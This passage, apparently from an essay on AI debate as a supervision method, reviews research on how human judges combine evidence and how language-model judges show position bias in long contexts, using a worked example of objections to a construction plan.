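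Chunking has a drawback, which is that people lose sight of the relations inside a chunk while they use it. A driver cannot tell from the speed dial how the speed would change if the journey took longer. Similarly, a judge who has settled on "no crane after week 30" may have trouble when the defender cites a clause that lets the builder extend the crane's hire, because the judge then has to recall the date inside that conclusion. The steel arrives in week 34, so a two-week extension would not answer the objection, but a six-week extension could.

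Some relations cannot be split without losing information, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips give a test for finding them. Suppose John played tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. You could store this as two lists, one of who played each game and one of where each game was played, and rebuild all three facts from them. If Mark also played soccer at the school, the lists would show that John played soccer and that soccer was played at the school. Someone combining them may then conclude that John played soccer at the school, which is not one of the four facts. A construction plan can mislead in the same way if one page matches crews to machines and another matches machines to floors, because neither page shows which crew uses which machine on which floor.

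The crane objection is easier than the graphs partly because the plan specifies one crane that leaves in one particular week. Halford, Wilson and Phillips note that when a variable can take only one value, people can fold it into a chunk without losing anything. For example, if Jenny is the only mother in a set of family facts, "Jenny's child" can replace a relation between mothers and children. Similarly, the judge only needs to check one combination of dates, rather than understand how every possible departure date would interact with every possible delivery date.

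That advantage disappears if the defender replies that the builders could simply reschedule. Whether they could may depend on how long the crane is hired for, when the steel arrives, which weeks the access road is closed and how much money is left in the budget, and a change to any of these alters what would work for the others. This is much closer to a four-way interaction. The judge can make it manageable again by asking the defender for one specific schedule and checking its dates and costs a few at a time.

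A judge has to relate less information at once for the cost estimates than for the crane. They can keep a running impression of the budget and adjust it after each estimate, though they may not adjust it correctly. Checking for redundancy is harder, because thirteen estimates form 78 pairs and any pair might share a cause. Nobody will compare every pair, but a judge who groups the estimates by supplier has only a few chunks to compare.

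### What rereading, notes and tables can change

A judge in a written debate can reread the transcript instead of keeping everything in mind. Cowan excluded experiments in which the display stays visible during recall, because people can then use the contents of working memory and refill it. A judge with a transcript can do the same, so the limit of four chunks does not restrict the judge to four excerpts in an afternoon. But Oberauer and colleagues think the same capacity probably also limits how much of the information in front of people they can think about at once, so a judge who can look up any excerpt may still be unable to consider all of them together.

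In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) studied how people reason about items they can see. Two groups, one of 40 people and one of 45, solved puzzles like Sudoku, in which each of four shapes can appear only once in every row and column of a four-by-four grid. Participants had to name the shape in one marked square. The grid stayed in view for about five seconds, and every puzzle could be solved in a single step. The groups were right 97% and 95% of the time when the answer depended on a single row or column, and 87% and 81% of the time when it depended on one row and one column together. When they had to combine several rows and columns, accuracy fell to 66% and 56%, where guessing would give 25%.

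Nobody had to remember the grid to reason about it, so forgetting is not a good explanation for the fall. The short time could explain it, because people with longer to look might have worked through the hard puzzles piece by piece. *Planning Following Stroke* describes an easier puzzle of this kind that can be solved that way. The solver first uses one column to work out that an empty cell must hold a green square. Once that cell is filled, one row is enough to show that the target is a pink cross.

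In another of Du and Sun's experiments, 220 college students read sets of statements such as "B is less than G" and put the letters in order. They could not make notes, but they could look at the statements for as long as they liked. Out of ten problems, they solved an average of 9.66 with three letters and 9.52 with four, a tiny but statistically significant difference. The students could easily build up an ordering one letter at a time, so they could split the task in a way that readers of the bar graphs could not. A judge with plenty of time should likewise do well on the crane, but time alone may not help much with an objection that is hard to split.

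Written notes keep a judge from mixing up items as well as from forgetting them. Once the judge has written "30" next to "crane leaves" and "34" next to "steel arrives", the notes show which date belongs to which event. The judge still has to see that these two dates, together with the other two facts, make the plan impossible. A table that puts the right entries side by side may help with that too.

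*Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph* (Boger and Franconeri, 2024) showed that the arrangement of values affects which relations people notice. People looked at a simple bar graph for 15 seconds and had to remember at least two interesting patterns. Each graph contained something absurd, such as a burger that had more calories on its own than with fries. When the two bars that revealed the absurdity were apart, 54% of people missed it in the burger graph, and 58% missed it in a graph of a phone whose battery lasted longer under a heavier load. When the two bars were next to each other, 24% and 32% missed it. Both graphs had only four bars, so holding four values was not enough to make people compare the right two. Boger and Franconeri counted six possible pairs in such a graph, not including larger patterns.

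In the debate about the construction plan, a panel of quotations in page order, like the one Michael and colleagues used, would put the two facts the judge most needs to join, the crane's departure and the equipment list, at opposite ends. Grouping the excerpts by objection and then by step would probably work better. The defender should be able to rearrange them as well, because Boger and Franconeri warn that someone who can steer readers towards the right comparison can also steer them towards the wrong one.

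Expertise could help by supplying ready-made chunks. Halford, Wilson and Phillips consider this one of its main functions, but they say that chunks take time to learn and depend on encountering the same combinations repeatedly. A judge who has run building sites may recognize at once that a crane is leaving before the heavy lifting is done, but many judges will never have seen anything like the artifact. General skill does not replace this familiarity. The participants in the 2005 study were experienced at reading interactions, but the particular patterns were new to them, and they did no better than chance on the hardest ones.

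The danger of the limit depends on whether judges notice they have reached it. The participants in that study lost confidence as their accuracy fell. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), one said that "everything fell apart" and they had to go back. A judge who feels like this about the crane can reread the pages or decline to rule, which is the graceful failure Bowman hoped for. But Halford also warned there that overloaded people may switch to a simplified version of the task that omits some considerations, and so decide wrongly. Many of Boger and Franconeri's viewers found interesting patterns without realizing they had missed the strangest one. An objector who states the conflict openly should make such an oversight less likely, since the judge at least knows which relation to look for.

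## How do people weigh many pieces of evidence, and when do more pieces persuade less?

A judge with good notes can keep track of all thirteen low cost estimates and still misjudge how much they prove together. An ideal judge multiplies likelihood ratios, so even weak supporting evidence strengthens the conclusion. People often do something closer to averaging, so adding weak supporting evidence to strong evidence can make them less confident.

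### Adding and averaging

The psychologist Norman Anderson began studying this in the 1960s and called his account information integration theory. In a typical experiment, people read a few adjectives describing a stranger and rated how much they would like that person. In Anderson's theory, each item has a value, which is the rating it would suggest on its own, and a weight, which is how much it counts. A person who adds sums the weighted values. A person who averages also divides by the total weight:

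*R* = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ)

Here *R* is the final rating, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the values of the items, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights. The person's impression before seeing any items has value *s*₀ and weight *w*₀.

Suppose the judge of the construction plan rates how doubtful the budget looks from 0 to 10, starting at 2. The objector has one strong excerpt, a supplier's quotation for concrete far above the budgeted price, which would suggest a 9 by itself. The weak excerpts are low estimates, and each would suggest only a 3. The starting rating and every excerpt have the same weight. An ideal judge starts with a 10% probability that the budget is too low, gives the strong excerpt a likelihood ratio of 10 and each weak one a ratio of 1.5, and treats the excerpts as independent.

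| What the judge has seen | Averaging judge's rating | Ideal judge's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 10% |
| The strong excerpt | 5.5 | 53% |
| The strong excerpt and 3 weak ones | 4.0 | 79% |
| The strong excerpt and 12 weak ones | 3.4 | 99% |
| The 12 weak ones alone | 2.9 | 94% |

Once the strong excerpt is in, the two judges' ratings move in opposite directions as weak excerpts are added. Giving the weak excerpts less weight slows the fall in the averaging judge's rating but doesn't stop it. At half weight, twelve of them still bring it down to 3.6. An objector with a purely cumulative case does worse, as the last row shows. Twelve weak hints raise the averaging judge's rating, because each is a 3 and the starting point is 2, but no number of them can lift it past 3.

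That small rise matches what experimenters see when all the items are alike, which Anderson called the set-size effect. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* (Nordmo and Selart, 2015) describes many other studies in which more information of the same kind persuaded people more, up to some limit. So adding and averaging make different predictions only when the items differ in strength.

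Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, tested that case with real public campaigns. They showed smokers either a list of ten reasons to quit from the US National Institutes of Health or only the two strongest reasons on it. On a seven-point scale, smokers who saw two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4, against 3.9 for those who saw ten. Only 34 smokers took part, but a second study, with 107 students and a campaign to get young people to vote, had a similar result. Students who saw the three strongest reasons were more ready to vote than those who also saw seven milder ones (6.3 against 5.5).

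People who write such lists do not expect this. When the researchers asked another 34 people to choose the smoking campaign that would persuade the most people, 88% picked the list of ten. In earlier work by Weaver and other colleagues, people designing a scholarship thought adding $15 for books would make a $1,750 award look more generous, but people judging the package found it less generous. An objector who includes every low estimate may be making the same mistake.

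Careful readers may be prone to this effect too. In a third study, on reasons to exercise, Weaver and colleagues found that adding weak reasons made the list less persuasive to people who said they enjoy thinking hard. People who did not enjoy it showed no reliable difference, and leaned slightly towards the longer list. This may be because weak reasons lower the average only when someone reads them properly.

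Adding a minor fault to a list of faults can weaken its effect, much as adding a minor attraction can weaken a list of attractions. Seta, Haire and Seta (2008), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, found that people reacted more strongly to one very bad event than to the same event accompanied by a mildly bad one. Given a choice, they preferred having both events to having only the very bad one. Similarly, a judge might be less alarmed by a wall across the only stairwell if the objector also mentions a misprinted page number.

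People sometimes add pieces of evidence together instead of averaging them. In one experiment on impressions of other people, participants read a very favourable or very unfavourable item about a person, then a milder one pointing the same way, and said whether the second item made them like the person more, less or just the same. In 65% of answers the milder item strengthened the impression, and it did so more often when both items were unfavourable. These participants were reporting the effect of the new item instead of rating the whole. A judge who is asked after each excerpt "does this make the budget more doubtful?" may therefore add, even if the same judge would average when asked for a single rating at the end.

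Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) describe results that do not fit the simplest averaging formula, in which weights are constant. The explanation that had received the most attention was that people give unfavourable items more weight than favourable or neutral ones. If that holds for plans, the supplier's quotation would count for more than a low estimate, and twelve low estimates would dilute it less, though they would still pull the rating down.

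### Details that prove nothing

Irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant evidence on people's judgments. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley named this the dilution effect in 1981. They asked people to predict behavior, such as how much electric shock a student would tolerate. When participants knew only the student's major, they made quite different predictions for engineering and music students. When they also read personal details unrelated to shocks, their predictions for the two groups moved closer together.

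In a debate, dilution helps the side with the weaker evidence. A defender who cannot answer the supplier's quotation could surround it with genuine but irrelevant excerpts about site fencing and the colour of the temporary offices. Whether that works on a judge depends on why dilution happens, and psychologists disagree about the cause.

*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces much of the effect to a rule of ordinary conversation. People assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant, so they look for a use for it. A judge has less reason to assume this of a debater who wants to win. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, think instead that the useless details in the 1981 experiments made the person seem a less typical member of the category, such as a less typical engineer. Details that fitted the stereotype could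 remove or reverse the effect. If they are right, the defender would do best to pick excerpts that make the plan look like the work of a careful builder, even if the excerpts have nothing to do with money. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine the evidence badly. Its experiment used simple visual stimuli and asked participants for likelihood ratios, so the researchers could compare each judgement with the correct value, as well as see which of two judgements was larger.

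Effort alone does not seem to help. People who expect to justify their answers may show a stronger dilution effect, because they try to use all the evidence they have. In another experiment, asking people to be unbiased or to prepare an explanation for others did not help, but asking them to consider the opposite conclusion removed the effect. In a debate, an opponent presents the opposite conclusion to the judge, which may help.

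Some experiments that look well suited to producing dilution also didn't find it. Nordmo and Selart gave 86 students two strong claims and one weak one, either for or against a fish-farming company, and compared them with students who had seen three strong claims. An earlier group of students had rated the claims by dividing 100 points among ten of them, giving the strong ones 13 to 23 points on average and the weak ones 2 to 4. Replacing a strong claim with a weak one made no detectable difference to the students' opinions, whether the claims were for or against the company. Nordmo and Selart compare this result with experiments by De Vries and colleagues on storing carbon dioxide underground, where completely irrelevant claims diluted strong ones but moderately relevant claims did not.

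### The last word, and the same word twice

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes how people revise an opinion as each piece of evidence arrives. When they evaluate a claim, evidence for it closes some fraction of the gap between their current belief and certainty. Evidence against it removes some fraction of their current belief, so the same evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

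Suppose a judge's belief in an objection starts at 0.5, and the judge hears one argument for it and one against. Each argument moves the belief halfway towards 1 or 0, respectively. If the argument for the objection comes first, belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the argument against comes first, belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. The judge ends up favouring whichever side came last. Two such arguments for the objection would raise belief to 0.875 in either order.

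*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested these predictions. When the evidence conflicted, participants gave too much weight to the later item, and more so when the two items were further apart in value. The effect persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task. Auditors also examine evidence piece by piece, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) sets out what the model implies for them.

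In an experiment by Sarnoff, only a quarter to a third of participants let the order of signals affect their beliefs, and those who did overreacted to the latest signal when it conflicted with what they already believed. The whole group also departed from ideal reasoning in another way, ending with more extreme beliefs when they updated after each signal than when they saw a single statistic that summarised all of them. An objector with thirteen low estimates would therefore do better to read them out than to state the total, even though the total contains the same information.

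The defender would prefer to speak last. Kovařík and Carey meant their test of swapping the speaking order for judges who reason perfectly from too few facts, but it would also detect a judge of this kind.

Repetition pushes judges towards believing too much. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. One group saw the signals separately. The other saw the first signal directly, then three reports, each averaging the first signal with one of the others. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knew the averaging rule could work out the original signals from the reports.

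Suppose the first signal is 200 and the other three are 100 each. The best estimate is their average, 125. The second group would see 200, 150, 150 and 150, and someone who averaged those numbers would estimate 162.5 because they had counted the first signal several times. Enke and Zimmermann gave each person a score from 0 (fully allowed for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw separate signals. In this example, a score of 0.68 means an estimate of about 150. Larger rewards barely changed the median, which was 0.65 when average earnings nearly doubled.

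In a simpler version of the task, the median score fell to 0, although scores still varied widely from person to person. According to the abstract of *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants had the computational skills they needed, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. The abstract also says that drawing their attention to the correlation and the separate signals behind it had large effects on what they believed. Barnes's honest debater, who has to argue about whether the quotes overlap, therefore does something useful just by raising the subject.

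The thirteen low estimates show how large the error could be. At a correlation of 0.2, they should leave a judge only 34% sure that the budget is too low. A judge who counted the surplus estimates at 0.68 of their full value would be about 87% sure, and so would accept an objection that the evidence does not support. The experiment measured something else, so the figure is only a rough guide. Averaging and ignoring overlap cause opposite errors, so a judge who does both could reach a sensible verdict by luck.

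### Does a fourth argument arouse suspicion?

Some persuasion research suggests that the number of arguments matters in itself, apart from the effects above. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) had students read either three or nine arguments, either strong or specious, for a new comprehensive exam at their university. Some students believed that the exam might start the following year, and others that it was ten years away. According to Weaver and colleagues' summary, students whom the exam might affect found three strong arguments more convincing than nine specious ones, while students with nothing at stake found the nine specious ones more convincing, apparently because they took the length of the list as a sign of a good case.

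People who care about an issue can still be persuaded more by a larger number of arguments when the arguments are good. Chaiken (1980) found that involved readers changed their minds more after six arguments than after two. A judge paid to get the verdict right would presumably respond like the involved readers, but one worn out by hours of reading excerpts may start to judge by how many there are.

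Shu and Carlson (2014) proposed a much lower limit of three claims. According to Marketing Week's *For product claims, three is the magic number*, they showed 296 people advertisements for a cereal, a shampoo, a restaurant, an ice cream parlour and a politician, each with between one and six claims. The shampoo, for example, made hair "cleaner" in the one-claim version, and each longer version added another adjective. People liked the products more with each claim up to three, and less after that. Carlson's explanation, in CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm*, is that a fourth claim makes consumers notice that someone is trying to persuade them, so they discount all the claims.

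Two further results fit that explanation. The peak at three did not appear when the source had no motive to persuade, or when participants were distracted. Nordmo and Selart report that distracted participants found four claims more persuasive than three, presumably because suspicion requires attention.

Later experiments have given mixed results. Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *When the "Charm of Three" Fades*, reproduced the peak at three, but only among consumers who were not picturing the product in use. Consumers who were picturing it liked the product better with more than three claims, and they were less sceptical. Nordmo and Selart found no peak in their main experiment. They asked 198 business students to imagine applying to the fish-farming company. A friend who worked there offered two, three or four claims that the company was good for the environment, and the students liked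 it significantly more after four than after two.

Half of the students heard the opposite case, from a friend at a competing company who said that the firm harmed the environment. This case is closer to an objector attacking a plan. These students were more aware of an attempt to persuade them and less inclined to believe the claims, and the number of claims they heard (two, three or four) made no significant difference. Nordmo and Selart suggest that people may reach saturation sooner with negative claims than with positive ones. But each version had only about 33 students, too few to rule out a modest effect, and the researchers acknowledge that the friend's job at a competitor was itself a reason for distrust.

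I would not expect a judge to stop listening at the fourth excerpt.

These experiments differ from a debate in three ways. An advertiser can easily add a fourth adjective that nobody checks, so a long list hints that the advertiser would say anything, whereas a debater cannot invent an excerpt. Consumers in the experiments rated how much they liked something, while a judge has to decide whether a claim is true, with an opponent ready to reply. A judge also knows from the start that both debaters want to win, so a fourth excerpt doesn't reveal a hidden motive.

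Some suspicion would still be reasonable, since the objector may have hand-picked the list. Averaging should worry an honest objector more, because it can make a judge less convinced even when the judge fully believes the excerpts.

### More information, more confidence

A judge may grow more confident with each excerpt without learning anything from the later ones. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) described an experiment with expert horse-race handicappers. According to Collins's account in *Additional information*, each expert chose from a list of 88 variables about horses and their past races the five, ten, twenty and forty he would most like to have. The researchers then gave him real data for forty past races, with the names removed. He predicted the first five horses in each race four times, once with each amount of information, and said how confident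 he was.

On average, the handicappers predicted no better with forty variables than with five, but their confidence rose steadily. They had chosen their five best variables first, so the other thirty-five may have largely repeated what those five showed. If judges behave the same way, their stated confidence after a long debate is poor evidence that the extra excerpts helped them.

Evidence in a trial, unlike a table of horse-racing data, can form a story. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie argued that jurors build an account of what happened, fill its gaps with their own knowledge of how people behave, and choose the verdict that best matches it, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence. In an experiment published in 1988, all the mock jurors heard the same evidence from a murder trial. The researchers presented each side's evidence either in the order of the events or in the order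 in which witnesses had testified, which scattered the events. When only the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events, 78% of jurors chose a guilty verdict, compared with 31% when only the defence's did.

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) found something similar with objective data. Explanations of the data that one person proposed to another shifted beliefs, especially when they fitted the data well.

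Stories could help an honest objector with both kinds of flaw. The crane objection is already a story, in which the crane leaves, the steel arrives and nothing can lift it. For the budget, the objector might say that the builder lowered every estimate to win the contract. The thirteen hints then become consequences of one decision, and a judge who thinks in stories no longer has to decide how much weight each deserves. But the defender can do the same with a story about a bulk discount, and a judge may prefer whichever story reads more smoothly. A good fit also shows only that the events in a story could have produced the excerpts, so the judge still has to ask how often the events in the other story would produce them.

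### Explaining each excerpt away

The defender may go through the list instead of telling a rival story. The concrete is cheap because the supplier is local, the scaffolding is cheap because the builder owns some, and so on, until the judge has a harmless explanation for every estimate and concludes that nothing suspicious remains.

In *United States v. Arvizu* (2002), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that courts must look at the circumstances of a stop as a whole, since facts that are innocent one by one can justify suspicion together. A Border Patrol agent had stopped a minivan on a back road in Arizona and found marijuana. Before the stop, he had noticed, among other things, that the driver slowed down on seeing him and looked stiff, that the children in the back had their knees raised as if their feet were resting on something, and that they waved in an oddly mechanical way. The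 appeals court considered ten such factors, gave seven of them little or no weight, largely because each could be innocent, and ruled that the rest did not justify the stop. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and rejected its "divide-and-conquer analysis".

The Court applied a low standard, reasonable suspicion, so the case does not establish how much a set of weak hints proves. Probability theory explains the mistake more clearly. The ratio of 1.5 for a low estimate already allows for harmless explanations, because it is based on the assumption that 40% of the estimates in a sound plan come out low. A defender who points out that local suppliers are cheap is giving one reason a sound plan might have a low estimate, and a judge who then drops the estimate counts that explanation twice.

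Thirteen unrelated explanations are also much less likely to all be true. If each estimate has a 40% chance of being low in a sound plan, all thirteen will be low in about one of every 149,000 sound plans. If the chance is 60% in an underfunded plan, all thirteen will be low in about one of every 766. That result is 195 times as likely in an underfunded plan, which is why the ideal judge reaches 96%.

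A single explanation for all thirteen low estimates weakens the case against the budget far more than a separate excuse for each. Suppose that one plan in a thousand, whether sound or underfunded, has a discount so broad that every estimate comes out low. Almost every sound plan with thirteen low estimates would then be one of these. The combined likelihood ratio would fall from 195 to about 2.3, and the judge should be only 20% sure that the budget is too low. So the judge should ask whether the defender is offering thirteen excuses or one and, if it is one, whether the plan mentions the discount.

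Item-by-item rebuttal is fair when it brings new evidence. If the defender quotes a signed contract for scaffolding at the budgeted price, the scaffolding estimate is no longer evidence of underfunding. Seven such contracts would leave six estimates unexplained, and an ideal judge would be 56% confident of underfunding. If the defender gave the same seven replies without contracts, the judge should remain close to 96% confident.

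### Judging the excerpts separately and combining them by rule

If people judge single items reasonably well but combine them badly, a fixed formula could do the combining. The judge would consider each estimate separately and say how many times more often it would appear in an underfunded plan than in a sound one. The formula would multiply these answers, so a weak hint could no longer reduce the effect of a strong one, and the order of the excerpts would not matter.

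Psychologists have compared rules with expert judgement since the 1950s, mostly for predictions such as whether a patient will recover or how a student will do. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses how to improve such predictions, including those made for parole decisions. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes) reports that formulas with the best possible weights beat expert intuition at predicting numerical outcomes. Cruder formulas, including ones that give every item equal weight, often beat expert intuition too. A rule treats the same evidence the same way every time, which people find hard to do.

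Two large reviews support the rules. Grove and colleagues (2000) compared rules with experts across 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Rules did substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) reviewed hiring and university admission decisions in which experts and rules used the same information. Combining that information by rule improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

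Researchers in these studies could check the weights against an outcome, such as a grade or a supervisor's rating. A judge who rates excerpts from an unfamiliar plan has no such outcome to check against, and multiplying the ratios magnifies any consistent error. If the judge gives each of the thirteen estimates a ratio of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the formula returns 54% instead of 96%. A ratio of 1.8 returns over 99%. Developers could reduce the error by having judges practise on finished projects, where it is known whether the budget held.

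Multiplying thirteen ratings would also introduce correlation neglect into every verdict, because it treats the ratings as independent. The debaters could first argue about which estimates share a supplier or a price list, and the judge could then rate each group as one item. This would force the judge to attend to the overlap, and doing so helped Enke and Zimmermann's participants.

The method cannot detect a flaw that lies in how facts relate to each other. Each of the four facts about the crane is about as likely to appear in a workable plan as in an unworkable one. A judge who rated the facts separately would give each a ratio of about 1, multiply them to get about 1, and pass an unworkable plan.

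## Do language models still miss evidence buried in the middle of a long text?

A language model judging a debate may fail to use a piece of evidence even though the whole transcript is in its context, the text it reads before it answers. In 2023, researchers found that models often missed a passage in the middle of a text that they would have used at the start or the end. The largest models have since mostly overcome this weakness, at least when a single passage holds the answer. Small models still have it, which matters in debate because the judge is usually weaker than the debaters.

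### The U-shaped curve of 2023

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Only one passage contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system could find that didn't contain it. The researchers then changed only the position of the answer passage in the list, so any resulting change in accuracy is a position effect.

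Accuracy was highest when the answer passage came first or last, and lower when it came in between. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, the drop could exceed 20%. This model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it saw only the answer passage, and 56.1% from memory with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst place, it scored lower than it did from memory.

Versions of the same models built for longer texts did no better than the standard versions on texts that both could read. A second task tested only whether a model could find one random identifier in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly, but several other models again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Stating the request before the list as well as after it made the lookup nearly perfect, but doing the same with the Wikipedia questions barely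 changed the results.

These texts were short by current standards. Twenty passages of at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) come to about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, and the pattern changed. Models generally did best with evidence near the end, and on long inputs they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. A model of that time reading the whole construction plan might therefore have been more likely to miss the crane's departure on page 41 than the steel work's requirements on page 212.

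### Why the start and the end have an advantage

Most language models process a text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token information from other tokens. Attention is causal if each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Residual connections add this information to the token's old representation instead of replacing it. The model predicts the next word from the last token, so a passage can affect the answer only if its information reaches that token.

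Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how much each token contributes to the last position in an untrained model, where each token attends equally to itself and every token before it. The simplest example is a two-layer model reading three tokens, at first without residual connections. After the first layer, the last token is an equal mixture of all three, the second is half itself and half the first, and the first is unchanged. The second layer mixes these results equally, so the last token becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third.

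If residual connections are added so that each token keeps half of its old representation at every layer, the shares become 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token has the smallest share because later tokens still carry information from the first token, and the last token now has a direct route to the output.

For a long text and no residual connections, Chowdhury's formula for a token's influence is

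(ln 1/*x*)ᴴ⁻¹ / (*H* − 1)!

where *x* is how far through the text the token stands, from 0 to 1, and *H* is the number of layers. The average influence over the whole text is 1. In a model with three layers, a token one hundredth of the way through has an influence of 10.6, against 0.24 for a token halfway through and 0.006 for one at nine tenths. Residual connections add a spike at the very last token.

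Chowdhury measured the predicted shape in an untrained copy of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model with half a billion parameters. Many researchers had attributed the advantage of text near the end of the input to how models encode word order, but removing that encoding from the untrained model made almost no difference.

The calculation describes a model only before training, because training teaches it to attend unequally. The trained version of Qwen2-0.5B still showed the U, and the ratio between the most and least influential positions grew from about 100 to about 1,000. This ratio compares how strongly a small change to each token would alter the final representation, and even a weak signal from the middle may be enough for a model to answer a question. Chowdhury says that the ratio does not directly measure whether a model can retrieve a fact, and that training might overcome the bias.

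Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a more cautious conclusion from a mathematical model that includes training. Causal attention can favour the start of a text, and residual connections can preserve an advantage that the end already has, but neither guarantees a U-shape on its own. They prove that a U-shape requires further conditions. The theory is a good reason to test any new judge for a position effect, but we cannot use it to predict how large the effect will be.

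### How large the effect is now

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 design in October with newer models. They gave each model 20 documents and placed the one containing the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions, with reasoning mode off.

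| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Most models still showed a U-shaped curve, but a shallow one. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions in 500, and even a model unaffected by position would show some gap between its best and worst results by chance.

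The two DeepSeek models tested had almost the same accuracy at every position in reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in this mode. In 25 of them, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 18 it had cited documents other than the most relevant one. The other 22 had no clear explanation. A judge of the crane objection also has to notice that passages conflict, so reasoning mode may help there for reasons that have little to do with position.

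The 2026 test was easier than the original in one respect. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random, while Liu and colleagues used related documents that did not contain the answer. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from weaker distractors. In a debate, the opponent chooses the competing text, so it is never random.

A drop of a few percentage points can still matter when a judge needs all four crane facts. If a worse position lowers the chance of taking in each fact from 95% to 93%, the chance of getting all four falls from 81% to 75%. If it lowers the chance for each fact by twenty points, to 75%, as it could in 2023, the chance of getting all four falls to 32%. These figures assume that misses are independent and that a gap measured on whole questions carries over to single facts.

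The order of the possible verdicts can matter too. On multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues moved the correct answer between options A and D. GPT-5.2's score varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese when it was asked to think step by step with reasoning mode off. DeepSeek-V4's score in English varied by 8.1 points when it answered at once and 1.5 when it worked step by step. A debate judge also picks between labelled answers, so developers should run each debate twice, swapping the labels the second time.

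A study of coding agents, which are models that write and edit software, found no position effect. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested one instruction at five positions in a 250-line file that the agent reads at the start of a session. The instruction was to begin every function (a self-contained piece of a program) with a particular comment. The agent complied in 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0% and 61.8% of functions, listed from the top position to the bottom. The differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.83).

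But the study could rule out only effects larger than about six points, and a Bayesian analysis gave no evidence that the effect was absent, so the result is compatible with gaps as small as those Li and colleagues found for large models. A standing rule also differs from a passage that a model has to find to answer a question.

McMillan found that the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. The decline was uneven and varied a lot between tasks, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. At that average rate, the odds would halve by the thirteenth function. If judges behave similarly, a judge told at the start to check every cost estimate for overlap might be less thorough by the thirteenth estimate, and repeating the instruction would be an easy precaution.

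### Training the effect away

Developers can reduce the position effect in small models with a little extra training. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) first recorded how a model answers each question when it sees only the document with the answer. They then put that document at a random place among 19 shuffled near misses and trained the model to give the same answer. For Vicuna-7B, which has seven billion parameters, this took 2,287 examples and 51 minutes on one graphics processor. On questions held back for a final test, its accuracy changed as follows:

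| Position of the answer among 20 documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.0% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 48.2% | 58.0% |
| After training | 55.1% | 57.0% | 61.1% | 64.5% | 65.7% |

The dip in the middle is gone, and accuracy at the worst position is 8.4 points higher than before. But the curve now slopes upwards, and the gap between the best and worst positions has only shrunk from 11.3 points to 10.6. Other models had flatter curves. In 12 comparisons across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average and worst-position accuracy rose every time. The spread between positions shrank significantly in nine comparisons, and three curves became statistically indistinguishable from flat.

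Ma and colleagues also showed that training data can give a model a position bias. Search systems put the best matches first, so the wrong documents that are easiest to mistake for right ones tend to come early. A model trained on lists in that order learns to rely less on early documents. When the researchers reversed the order, the bias shifted back towards the start.

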